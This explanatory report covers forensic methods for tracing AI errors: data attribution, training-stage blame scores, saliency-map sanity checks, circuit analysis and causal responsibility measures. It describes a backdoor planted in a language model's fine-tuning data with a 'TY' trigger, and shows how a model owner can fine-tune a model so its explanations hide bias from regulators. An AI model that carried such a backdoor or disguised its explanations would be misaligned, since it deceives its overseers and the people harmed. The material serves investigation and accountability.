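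The method's predictions get worse as the share of removed data grows towards 20%, because they extrapolate from very small changes in the training examples' weights. The method also works only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also reports that whether the results are valid depends on the training recipe. A manufacturer may therefore have to choose a suitable training procedure before anything has gone wrong.

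### Finding poisoned examples

An error is easiest to trace when someone has deliberately altered the training data to cause it. Koh and Liang used influence functions to design such an attack on a network that distinguished dogs from fish, in which they retrained only the last layer. By altering one of the 1,800 training images too slightly for anyone to notice, they made the network misclassify a chosen test image in 57% of 591 cases. Altering ten images worked in all but one case. Because the altered images caused these errors, an investigator who restored them and retrained the network would correct the misclassification.

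*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested methods for finding poisoned examples in a language model's fine-tuning data. The researchers took 5,000 ordinary instructions and poisoned 5% of them by adding "TY" at the start and changing the sentiment of the response. This created a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave as the attacker wants. Methods based on gradients of the parameters did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A method based on gradients of the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples with almost 100% precision.

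*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) considers a company whose code-completion model has produced malicious code. The investigators do not know the attacker's strategy or the number of planted examples, but the study covers only errors caused by a backdoor, and a real investigator cannot assume that a backdoor was the cause. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) recommends always considering that a model may have worked as trained and caused harm without any attack. It also advises treating data attribution as an indicator of a cause, not as automatic proof.

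### Errors without guilty examples

The intruder in the clinic altered the melanoma photograph after training had ended, so the training data may contain nothing suspicious. If the error comes from a non-robust feature found throughout the dataset, the classifier learned to rely on it from almost every melanoma photograph. Suppose 50,000 photographs contributed equally. Removing the 100 that an influence method ranked highest would remove only 0.2% of the evidence for the feature, and the classifier would probably make the same error.

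The method would still rank some photograph first. The gap between the top examples and the rest is more informative. In the hospital data, the four children had far more influence than everyone else, whereas a gradual decline in influence suggests that no small group of examples caused the error.

An attacker can also change the ranking. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) points out that the misclassified input affects an influence score only through its gradient. In the two-parameter example, if the perturbation changed the melanoma's gradient from (0.4, −0.2) to (0.4, 0.2), the training photograph's estimated effect would go from +0.0007 to −0.0005. The photograph would then appear to have helped the classifier with the original melanoma and hurt it on the altered one, although neither the photograph nor the classifier had changed. An investigator who has both versions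 of the input should calculate the influences for each.

Even a stable ranking of training examples needs interpretation. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that an example can score highly because it shares a feature with the input that merely tends to occur alongside the property under investigation. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) notes that someone acting in bad faith could also choose the attribution method that supports their claims and ignore the negative results from others.

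### Attributing an error to a training stage

Often no single person is responsible for an individual training photograph, but a whole stage of training is usually one company's decision. One company might have trained the mole classifier as a general image model, the manufacturer might then have fine-tuned it on moles, and a contractor might later have updated it with photographs from new clinics. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes accountability attribution, a way to divide credit or blame for a model's output among such stages.

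They define a stage S as a set of training steps. Its effect on the output for an input x is:

effect of S = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S)

Here θ stands for the final parameters, and "θ without S" for the parameters training would have produced if the steps in S had left the model unchanged and all the other steps had still run. The function γ measures performance, for which the researchers used the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. Suppose the finished classifier gives "melanoma" a probability of 10% for the altered photograph and would have given it 5% without the manufacturer's fine-tuning. The effect is ln 0.10 − ln 0.05, or about +0.69, so the fine-tuning helped.

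The first term comes from the finished model. The second could be found by retraining the model without the stage, but Zhang and colleagues estimate it from a record of the original training run.

### Carrying an update forward

Imagine two copies of a model with one parameter, where one copy skips a single training step. Right after that step, the copies differ by the size of the skipped update, d. At the next step, each copy moves against its own gradient, scaled by the learning rate η. Because the copies are at slightly different points, their gradients differ by about h × d, where h is the curvature. The difference between the copies therefore becomes:

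d × (1 − ηh)

Later training can shrink the effect of an early mistake or make it much larger. If the learning rate η is 0.1 and the curvature of the loss h is 2, each later step multiplies the difference made by a skipped update by 0.8, so a difference of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.05 after ten steps. If h is −2, each step multiplies the difference by 1.2, and it grows to about 3.1.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to all the parameters at once. Their version also includes momentum (a running total of past gradients that many training procedures use to choose the next update) and weight decay, which keeps weights small. They estimate the effect of one step by carrying the difference forward to the end of training and multiplying it by the gradient of γ. The score for a stage is the sum of these estimates over its steps. The part carried forward does not depend on the input, so a manufacturer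 could calculate it once and use it for any later error.

### Spurious correlations and toxic comments

Zhang and colleagues first looked for stages of training that had taught a model a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no causal connection to it. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, blonde hair is associated with gender. They trained a ResNet on 4,000 of these photographs to recognise blonde hair, divided the training into ten stages, and scored each stage by how much it helped the model's output predict gender instead.

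They then retrained the model without certain stages. Skipping the two stages with the highest scores lowered the log-likelihood for gender by 0.113, so the probability the model gave to the person's gender fell by about 11% on average. Skipping the stage with the lowest score raised the log-likelihood by 0.086. They repeated the test with Google's language model Gemma-3, which they fine-tuned on 5,000 public comments to detect toxicity. The unwanted pattern was a link between toxicity and religious terms such as "Christian". Eight stages had positive scores and two had negative scores. Skipping the three stages with the highest scores made the model's output less predictive of the religious terms, while skipping the two with negative scores made it more predictive of them.

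The scores correctly predicted the direction of the change in each case, though the effects on CelebA were modest. The stages were also slices of a single training run, and nobody had made a separate decision to carry out any one of them. If one slice came top of the list, an engineer would know where to look, but a forum would still have nobody to question.

Another experiment used three stages with different data. For the toxicity model, the stages contained comments mentioning Christian, Black and male identity. For a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, they contained images from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The researchers retrained each model, leaving out one stage at a time, and calculated the correlation between the estimated and actual effects across test examples. They compared their score with DVEmb, an earlier method for individual training examples, which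 they adapted to whole stages.

| Data | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | DVEmb | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Celebrity photographs | Zhang and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Public comments | DVEmb | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Public comments | Zhang and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | DVEmb | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Chest X-rays | Zhang and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

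The new score did better in eight of the nine comparisons. But each correlation measures how well the score predicts which test examples a single stage helped most. It would be just as high if every estimate for that stage were a third of the true effect. To divide blame among three companies, a forum would need to know how the effects of different stages compare in size, which these correlations do not test.

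### How far the approximation holds

Adding up the effects of single training steps can misstate their combined effect. Suppose a parameter starts at 0, and each of the ten steps in a stage moves it a fifth of the remaining distance towards 1. The stage takes it to 0.89. Skipping any one step would lower the result by only 0.027, because the other steps would make up most of the difference. The ten single-step effects therefore add up to 0.27, less than a third of the stage's total effect. Influence functions have a similar weakness. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) notes that first-order estimates can be inaccurate for a whole group of examples, because removing a group can change the parameters a lot.

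Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit on the error of a first-order estimate that treats the stage as one block:

error ≤ ½ L D² e^(2ηΛT)

D is the total size of the stage's updates, η is the highest learning rate, Λ measures how unstable training is, and T is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. L depends mainly on how quickly the curvature changes. If 2ηΛ is 0.01, the exponential factor is about 2.7 for a stage that began 100 steps before the end of training and about 22,000 for one that began 1,000 steps before. The actual error may be much smaller, but the limit is too loose to be useful for early stages. This is a serious gap for the problem of many hands, because a manufacturer may well want to blame the company that trained the original model.

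The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, causes further errors. The formula assumes stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but developers train most current models with AdamW, which also scales each parameter's updates according to the recent size of its gradients. Skipping one update therefore changes the scale of later ones. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with AdamW and compared estimates for individual training examples with the results of retraining. For GPT-2 at an intermediate learning rate, the rank correlation between the two was 0.43 with DVEmb, which assumes plain gradient descent, and 0.83 with a formula they derived for AdamW.

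Even with the correct formula for AdamW, the first-order approximation still introduced error. In a small image network, the rank correlation using this formula was 0.79 at a low learning rate but only 0.09 at a rate 100 times as high. Deng and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when more steps remained, consistent with the limit above. They did not test the stage score, but it uses the same approximation and also lacks AdamW's scaling.

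Stage scores also depend on the cause being concentrated in time. When Zhang and colleagues put backdoor examples into a few batches of CIFAR-10 training data, the scores for those batches clearly stood out, but when they spread the examples evenly over all the batches, the scores no longer distinguished one batch from another. A non-robust feature that appears in almost every photograph is spread at least as evenly, so stage scores probably couldn't trace it to particular batches either.

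The method needs the gradients and the optimiser's state saved during training, which a manufacturer may not have. Saving them made training three to six times slower for the ResNets, but only 10% to 20% slower for language models in which the researchers trained a small set of added parameters. The largest model in these timing tests had 410 million parameters, and it is unclear whether the method can handle much larger ones.

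### The comparison that blame requires

Even perfect estimates would compare what happened with a world in which the training stage never took place, which is rarely the alternative a forum has in mind. Without the manufacturer's fine-tuning, the classifier could hardly recognise melanomas. The patient's complaint is that the manufacturer should have fine-tuned it more carefully, for example with adversarial training.

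The two comparisons can give effects with opposite signs. In the earlier example, fine-tuning raised the probability of "melanoma" for the altered photograph from 5% to 10%, an effect of +0.69. If careful fine-tuning would have raised it to 80%, the effect of the manufacturer's fine-tuning relative to careful fine-tuning is ln 0.10 − ln 0.80, or about −2.1. The manufacturer deserves credit for the improvement, but the shortfall from careful fine-tuning supports a finding of fault.

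Conversely, the contractor's update might use accurate, well-chosen photographs from new clinics and still make the classifier slightly worse on the patient's type of mole. The stage gets a negative score because skipping it would have prevented the error, even though the contractor may have done nothing wrong.

The definition could accommodate the second comparison by replacing "θ without S" with the parameters that a careful version of the stage would have produced. The estimate cannot, because it works from recorded updates, and nobody has recorded the updates of a stage that did not happen. If the alleged carelessness consists of a few wrong labels, Koh and Liang offer a partial solution. They also derived a formula for replacing a training example z with a corrected version z′:

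change in the loss on x ≈ (1/n) ∇L(x) · H⁻¹(∇L(z) − ∇L(z′))

This has the same weaknesses in deep networks as the formula for removing an example. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that influence estimates for language models can be poor predictors of what happens when the data is reweighted or filtered. It also compares deleting influential examples with rewriting them.

The forum would first have to set a standard of due care. If that standard called for adversarial training, someone would have to carry it out. The manufacturer could go back to the model as it was before fine-tuning, repeat the fine-tuning with adversarial training, and then reapply the contractor's update. Repeating this several times with the data in different random orders would show whether any improvement was more than chance.

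Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their scores as proof of individual fault, because a stage may reflect many earlier choices about data collection, labelling and infrastructure. They also warn that companies could disclose only favourable results. A manufacturer that holds the only copy of the training records could do this easily, so an outside investigator would need access to the records as well as the scores.

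## How can an investigator tell whether an internal explanation is true?

The manufacturer and the patient could each call an expert who has looked inside the mole classifier, and the experts could disagree. The court has no correct explanation to compare theirs with, so it can only ask what evidence would have shown each explanation to be wrong, and whether the expert looked for it.

Researchers developed many of these checks for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that a method ranks as most influential on the output. The simplest method uses the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Similar checks apply to explanations based on features or circuits.

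### Explanations that do not depend on the model

An explanation of what a classifier learned should be different if the classifier had learned something else. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and comparing the saliency maps before and after. Maps based on the plain gradient changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, produced almost the same map however many layers they randomised.

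*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also tested explanations of networks trained to fit more than 95% of a set of shuffled training labels. Such a network can only have memorised its training images, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer.

Judging the maps by eye was unreliable. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the picture. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights, but the correlation between the signed values in the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the picture and the baseline. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model, also produced maps very similar to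 those of some saliency methods. A map that outlines a mole may therefore show only that the photograph contains a mole.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the choice of task can distort these tests. When a picture contains a single object, a map has little else to highlight. In the revised tests, each picture contained a shape and a digit, and one network learned to name the shape while another learned to name the digit. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. The paper accepts that nobody should use a method whose maps are independent of the model, and disputes only which methods have that fault.

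Sparse autoencoders, a newer tool, have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained them on language models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well as features from trained models on how easily an automatic system could describe them and how accurately they reconstructed the activations. An expert who finds readable features in the mole classifier should therefore repeat the analysis on an untrained copy.

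### Faults that someone planted

A more demanding test is to plant a known fault and see whether the explanation reveals it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network classified images of the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so the researchers knew it had learned to use the backgrounds.

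The researchers compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. Identical maps score 1 on their scale, and a random map scores about 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two scored below 0.08. With a more lenient ideal, which took account of each method's own map of the background without the animal, all 15 scored at least 0.78. The researchers concluded that the methods can diagnose this fault, though the two low scores show that this depends partly on which ideal map is used.

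The methods did worse at detecting wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps for a mislabelled picture with maps for the same picture from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so a person looking at the map could hardly have noticed the fault.

In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw each model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. A sound model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with three kinds of map, and a model that relied on backgrounds got 2, 2 and 3. Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because of its wrong predictions rather than the maps. A court could not rely on the prediction in this way, because everyone in the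 patient's case already knows it was wrong.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations have often confirmed faults that someone already suspected but seem poor at revealing unexpected ones. An expert who suspects that the mole classifier relies on a faint texture could train a copy to depend on a known texture, attack the copy by reversing that texture, and check whether the chosen explanation method finds it. If the method misses it, then finding no texture in the real case is little evidence that none was involved.

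### Explanations that change when the prediction does not

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports that adding random noise to handwritten digits altered the explanations considerably, although the predicted probability hardly changed. The effect was dramatic for LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs around one input.

Deliberate changes can have a larger effect. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* describes attacks that work like ordinary adversarial attacks, except that each step pushes the saliency map further from the original without changing the label. The researchers tested them on 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. In their examples, the altered photographs looked the same to a person, but the highlighted area moved to parts of the picture that people would consider irrelevant. This happened with both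 Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient.

A function that outputs the larger of its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, shows how an explanation can change abruptly. At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the first input gets all the credit. At (0.99, 1.00) the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1), so the second input gets all the credit. Many deep networks contain a huge number of such switches. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises research showing that, in such networks, the attribution map can change by an arbitrarily large amount while the output hardly changes.

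One remedy is to limit the change in an explanation to a fixed multiple of the change in the input. SmoothGrad approximates this by averaging the maps for many noisy copies of a picture. In the example, it would give each input about half the credit at both points. This is more stable, but it describes the function's average behaviour near each point rather than its behaviour at that point, where only one input mattered.

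Stability is therefore poor evidence of truth. Both gradients in the example are correct for their own inputs, whereas the maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed the same even when the model changed. Investigators should also expect some instability near an adversarial example, because the model's output changes sharply there. An expert should repeat the explanation on slightly noisy copies of the photograph that keep the same label, and rely only on conclusions that hold for nearly all of them.

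### Explanations arranged by an interested party

The party with the most to lose from an investigation often controls the model. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) showed that a model's owner can train it a little further so that its saliency maps mislead while its answers stay nearly the same. On ImageNet, this lowered accuracy by about 2%. The maps became misleading across the whole test set, not just for chosen pictures, and manipulating one method's maps also made other methods' maps misleading. The manipulation worked on Grad-CAM, which had passed the sanity checks.

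In another demonstration, a network that predicted people's incomes at first appeared to rely heavily on race and sex. After the extra training, the explanation gave both little importance, although accuracy barely changed. Heo and colleagues argue that a regulator who received only the altered model could not detect the bias from its explanations. Detecting it would require the original model or the training data, which owners do not usually disclose. The published commitment that Kroll and colleagues proposed would expose a manufacturer that swapped the model after the failure, but not one that manipulated it before the sale.

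A model's behaviour is harder to disguise than its explanations. Changing only the race in a person's data would still expose the income model's discrimination, provided the test inputs are realistic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites research in which a model discriminated on real data but produced innocent-looking explanations under LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Both methods query the model with variations of the input.

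*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers a guarantee for classifiers that take a vote among predictions based on random subsets of the input features. If an attacker changes the label by altering at most T features, a calculable minimum number of the altered features must appear among those the method ranks highest. This is because the attacker can affect only the votes of subsets that contain an altered feature. The guarantee could help when someone has replaced a few words in a text, but it offers little against a perturbation that changes every pixel of an image slightly, since T would then be the total number of pixels.

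### Several circuits for one behaviour

An honest and stable explanation may still be one of many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

A program can compute the exclusive-or of A and B as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two methods give the same answers but have different intermediate steps. When both inputs are 1, the first method's intermediate values, "A or B" and "A and B", are both true, while the second's, "A without B" and "B without A", are both false. An explanation of the network should establish which steps the network uses.

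Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly with everything else removed. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations, meaning different assignments of logical steps to units that all fitted the recorded activations. The researchers also started from two candidate methods of calculation and looked for units that carried out their steps. To test a match, they swapped intermediate values between runs and checked that the network's answer changed as the method predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method, so even this test did not single out one explanation.

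The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks and accept that large models may behave differently, though they think someone would have to show why. Some of the 85 circuits may also be spare capacity, since the whole network does not necessarily rely on every circuit that works alone. The researchers add that people who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation.

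A court needs a single explanation only when the differences between the possible explanations affect its decision. If every circuit that passes the tests depends on the same faint texture, the experts can disagree about the other details. If only some of the circuits depend on it, an expert who presents just one has in effect chosen the conclusion for the court.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Suppose border irregularity and colour variation nearly always occur together, and two equally accurate classifiers are trained on the same data. One relies mainly on the border and the other on colour. A faithful ranking puts the border first for one classifier and colour first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete one must put one feature above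 the other, so no ranking can be all three. An explanation of a single case does not need to be stable, because it only has to be true of the classifier the clinic bought.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

The search for a circuit starts from a collection of examples, such as pictures of crocodiles, and replacing a few pictures can produce a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this. For image networks, they repeat the search 1,000 times, and each picture has a 60% chance of being deleted each time. They certify a neuron as part of the circuit if they are confident that the search would select it more than 95% of the time, and as outside the circuit if they are confident that the search would leave it out that often. They count all other neurons as undecided and leave them out of the circuit.

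The number of edits the guarantee covers is:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Here τ is the required share of searches and p is the probability of deletion. If τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so r is 1. With 99.9% confidence, every neuron certified as in or out would keep that status if someone added, removed or replaced any one picture. With larger collections, the guarantee can cover up to 59 edits.

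The guarantee does not cover changes to the photograph under investigation. It also does not show that the circuit is the only one that fits, or that it contains everything the network uses. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model.

Their accuracy figures for ResNet-101 show why this matters for explaining errors. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers tend to misclassify them.

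| Photographs | Whole network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. The high scores show that the circuits are sufficient to recognise a class. But on most of the ImageNet-A pictures, the certified circuit was right where the whole network was wrong. Such a circuit leaves out whatever caused the error, which is what an investigator needs to find.

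### Finding the place but not the repair

Experts often support a claim about where in a model an error arose by changing that part and showing that the error disappears. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, outputs correctly.

They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding noise to the building's name lowered this to 0.001. They then restored activations from the undisturbed run, a few layers at a time, to see which ones brought the answer back. Separately, they edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, and measured how well each edit worked.

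Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best where tracing locates a fact, as they should if the fact is stored there. They found almost no relationship between the tracing result and the edit's success. In layer 6, the editing method's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. For four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, tracing explained at most about another 3% of the variation.

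They still think tracing shows where the model carries information during a run, but they treat where a change would best alter the answer as a separate question. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has built up in others.

The study covers short factual prompts in two language models, not adversarial errors. Like Wang and Sato's results for image classifiers, it suggests that a successful repair is weak evidence of where an error arose.

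### What an attribution cannot reveal

People often assume that if an attribution method gives an input a large positive share of the score, raising that input would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the shares add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline.
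- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each share depends only on that input's own function and baseline.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The problem already appears with a single input. Suppose a classifier scores moles only by border irregularity, the patient's mole has a value of 1, and the baseline is 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). Consider three possible classifiers, each made of straight lines:

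| Classifier | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |

A and B have the same attribution, but a slightly more irregular border raises the score in A and lowers it in B. A and C behave identically near the patient's mole, but C has an attribution of zero. The attribution depends on the distant baseline, so it doesn't measure how small changes to this mole affect the score.

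The general theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes in question, and the type of model must be flexible enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks can. Under these conditions, no rule that uses the attribution to decide between two behaviours can guarantee better results than guessing without looking at the model. For example, if a rule is guaranteed to recognise rising behaviour with a probability of 80%, its guarantee for falling behaviour cannot exceed 20%.

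The theorem concerns the worst case, which might not arise in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

Despite this result, attributions are reliable for linear models, and the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change to the input. An investigator can also change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to tell whether a model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, the test would detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm.

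In the patient's case, an expert who has the original photograph can use it as the baseline. The shares then add up to the damage the perturbation did. The theorem also no longer applies to questions about undoing the perturbation, because the baseline lies within the range of changes those questions cover. A pixel's share may still differ from the effect of restoring that pixel, because pixels interact in a deep network. The expert can measure the effect of restoring pixels directly by restoring groups of them and running the classifier again.

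### How far to trust an intervention

Suppose one unit in the mole classifier is active for every misclassified photograph because it responds to the faint texture, but the next layer gives it a weight of zero. Its activity correlates perfectly with the errors without causing any of them. Switching the unit off would show this, because the output would not change. For this reason, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, treat observation as a source of hypotheses and intervention as the way to test them.

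Investigators commonly replace an activation with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value from another input. In one demonstration, a network had correctly classified a recording of rain. Researchers then replaced the activations of one early block with those from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed.

But an intervention can also put a model into a state that it never normally enters. Suppose a classifier computes its melanoma score from two activations:

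z = 2b − 10 × max(0, b − a − 0.5)

On ordinary photographs a and b are always equal, so the second term is zero and the score depends only on b. When both are 1, the score is 2. If an expert sets a to zero, the second term becomes 5 and the score falls to −3, which means "harmless". The expert might conclude that a carries the evidence for melanoma, although a never affects the score of an ordinary photograph. Replacing a with an average value of 0.8 leaves the score at 2. An average can also mislead if the activation is always high or low, never in between.

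Méloux and colleagues report critics' argument that an intervention can activate such dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the model works. Defenders of one method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. That may satisfy an engineer, but a court wants to know what happened when the classifier processed the patient's photograph.

An adversarial perturbation could itself push a and b apart, and the normally dormant term would then be the real cause of the error. To check this, the expert can record the activations from the altered photograph before intervening and see whether the term was above zero. The expert can also try several replacement values and compare each with the range that ordinary photographs produce, because a conclusion that depends on a single unnatural value is weakly supported.

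### Who can repeat the analysis

Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that other people can test and reproduce. Anyone who can run a model can test changes to its inputs, but randomising weights, patching activations and searching for circuits require access to its internals. Planting a fault also requires the training method, and showing that a model has been manipulated may require the original version. If only the manufacturer has these, any false claims its expert makes are hard to refute.

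Developers of the largest AI models have begun to give outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff members at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

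The patient's expert would need the manufacturer's consent or a court order to obtain evidence, and would still need the computing power and skill to repeat the analysis.

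## When a failure has several causes, which one is responsible?

Suppose the patient's expert gets full access to the mole classifier, and both experts agree on how the error arose. The intruder weakened a faint texture in the photograph, the classifier relied heavily on that texture, and it labelled the melanoma "harmless". The court must still decide who is accountable for the missed diagnosis, and the experts' account includes at least five causes.

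| Cause | What would probably have happened without it | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The perturbation | The classifier would have recognised the melanoma | The intruder |
| Reliance on the texture | The same perturbation would hardly have moved the score | The manufacturer |
| Training for accuracy alone | Adversarial training might have produced a classifier that resisted the attack | The manufacturer |
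| No second check | A doctor looking at the photograph might have seen the melanoma | The clinic |
| The decision to use the classifier | A dermatologist would have examined the mole | The manufacturer and the clinic |

The middle column applies what lawyers call the "but for" test: would the harm have happened without this event? We can answer this for the perturbation by running the classifier on the original photograph, but the other rows require retraining a model or estimating what a doctor would have noticed. If the answers are as the table suggests, all five causes pass the test, so it does not single anyone out. This is the problem of many hands again, and in medicine the duties themselves are often vague. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for the lack of clear responsibility for buying, checking, monitoring and correcting clinical AI.

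### When two causes are each enough

The but-for test can also fail to identify any cause. In the simple mole classifier, a typical melanoma scores 5, and lowering the texture by 0.03 reduces the score to −1, which means "harmless". Suppose the intruder lowers the texture by 0.03 and a fault in the clinic's camera lowers it by another 0.03, which brings the score to −7. Removing either change alone would only raise the score to −1, and the label would still be "harmless", so neither the intruder nor the camera fault caused the error under the but-for test.

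In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that avoids this result. It starts from a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation showing how each depends on the others. Here P is 1 if the intruder altered the photograph, C is 1 if the camera was faulty, and E is 1 if the classifier made the error. The equation for E is E = 1 if P = 1 or C = 1.

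Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out the definition in three conditions. An event is a cause of a harm if:

- The event and the harm both happened.
- There is some way of setting the other variables, called a contingency, under which the harm depends on the event. Under the same contingency, the harm must still occur if the event does, even when any of the steps between them are put back to their actual values.
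- The event includes nothing superfluous.

Under the contingency that the camera works (C = 0), the error happens if and only if the intruder alters the photograph, so the perturbation is a cause. By the same reasoning, the camera fault is also a cause under the contingency that the photograph is unaltered (P = 0).

The requirement about intermediate steps deals with potential causes that never took effect. Suppose there is no camera fault, but a second intruder has installed a program that alters only unaltered photographs. The first intruder has already altered the photograph, so the program does nothing. If the first intruder had stayed away, the program would have caused the same error, so the first intruder could argue that the attack made no difference.

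Under the definition, the first intruder is a cause of the error and the second is not. The error depends on the second intruder's program only if we imagine that the first intruder stayed away. But the program actually did nothing, and if it also does nothing in this imagined case, there is no error even with the program installed, so the second intruder fails the test. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first, so her throw broke the bottle, although Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

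### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern turned this definition into a measure. The degree of responsibility of a cause is:

1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the harm depended on this cause alone. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters would have to switch before a given voter's vote became decisive, at 6–5. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six majority voters is decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0. In a 1,001–0 result, each voter's degree would be 1/501.

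According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure roughly matches the way people assign responsibility. But the degrees are not shares, because they need not add up to 1. Those of the six majority voters add up to 6, and those of the 11 unanimous voters to about 1.8. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also notes that the degree does not behave like a probability, although it always lies between 0 and 1.

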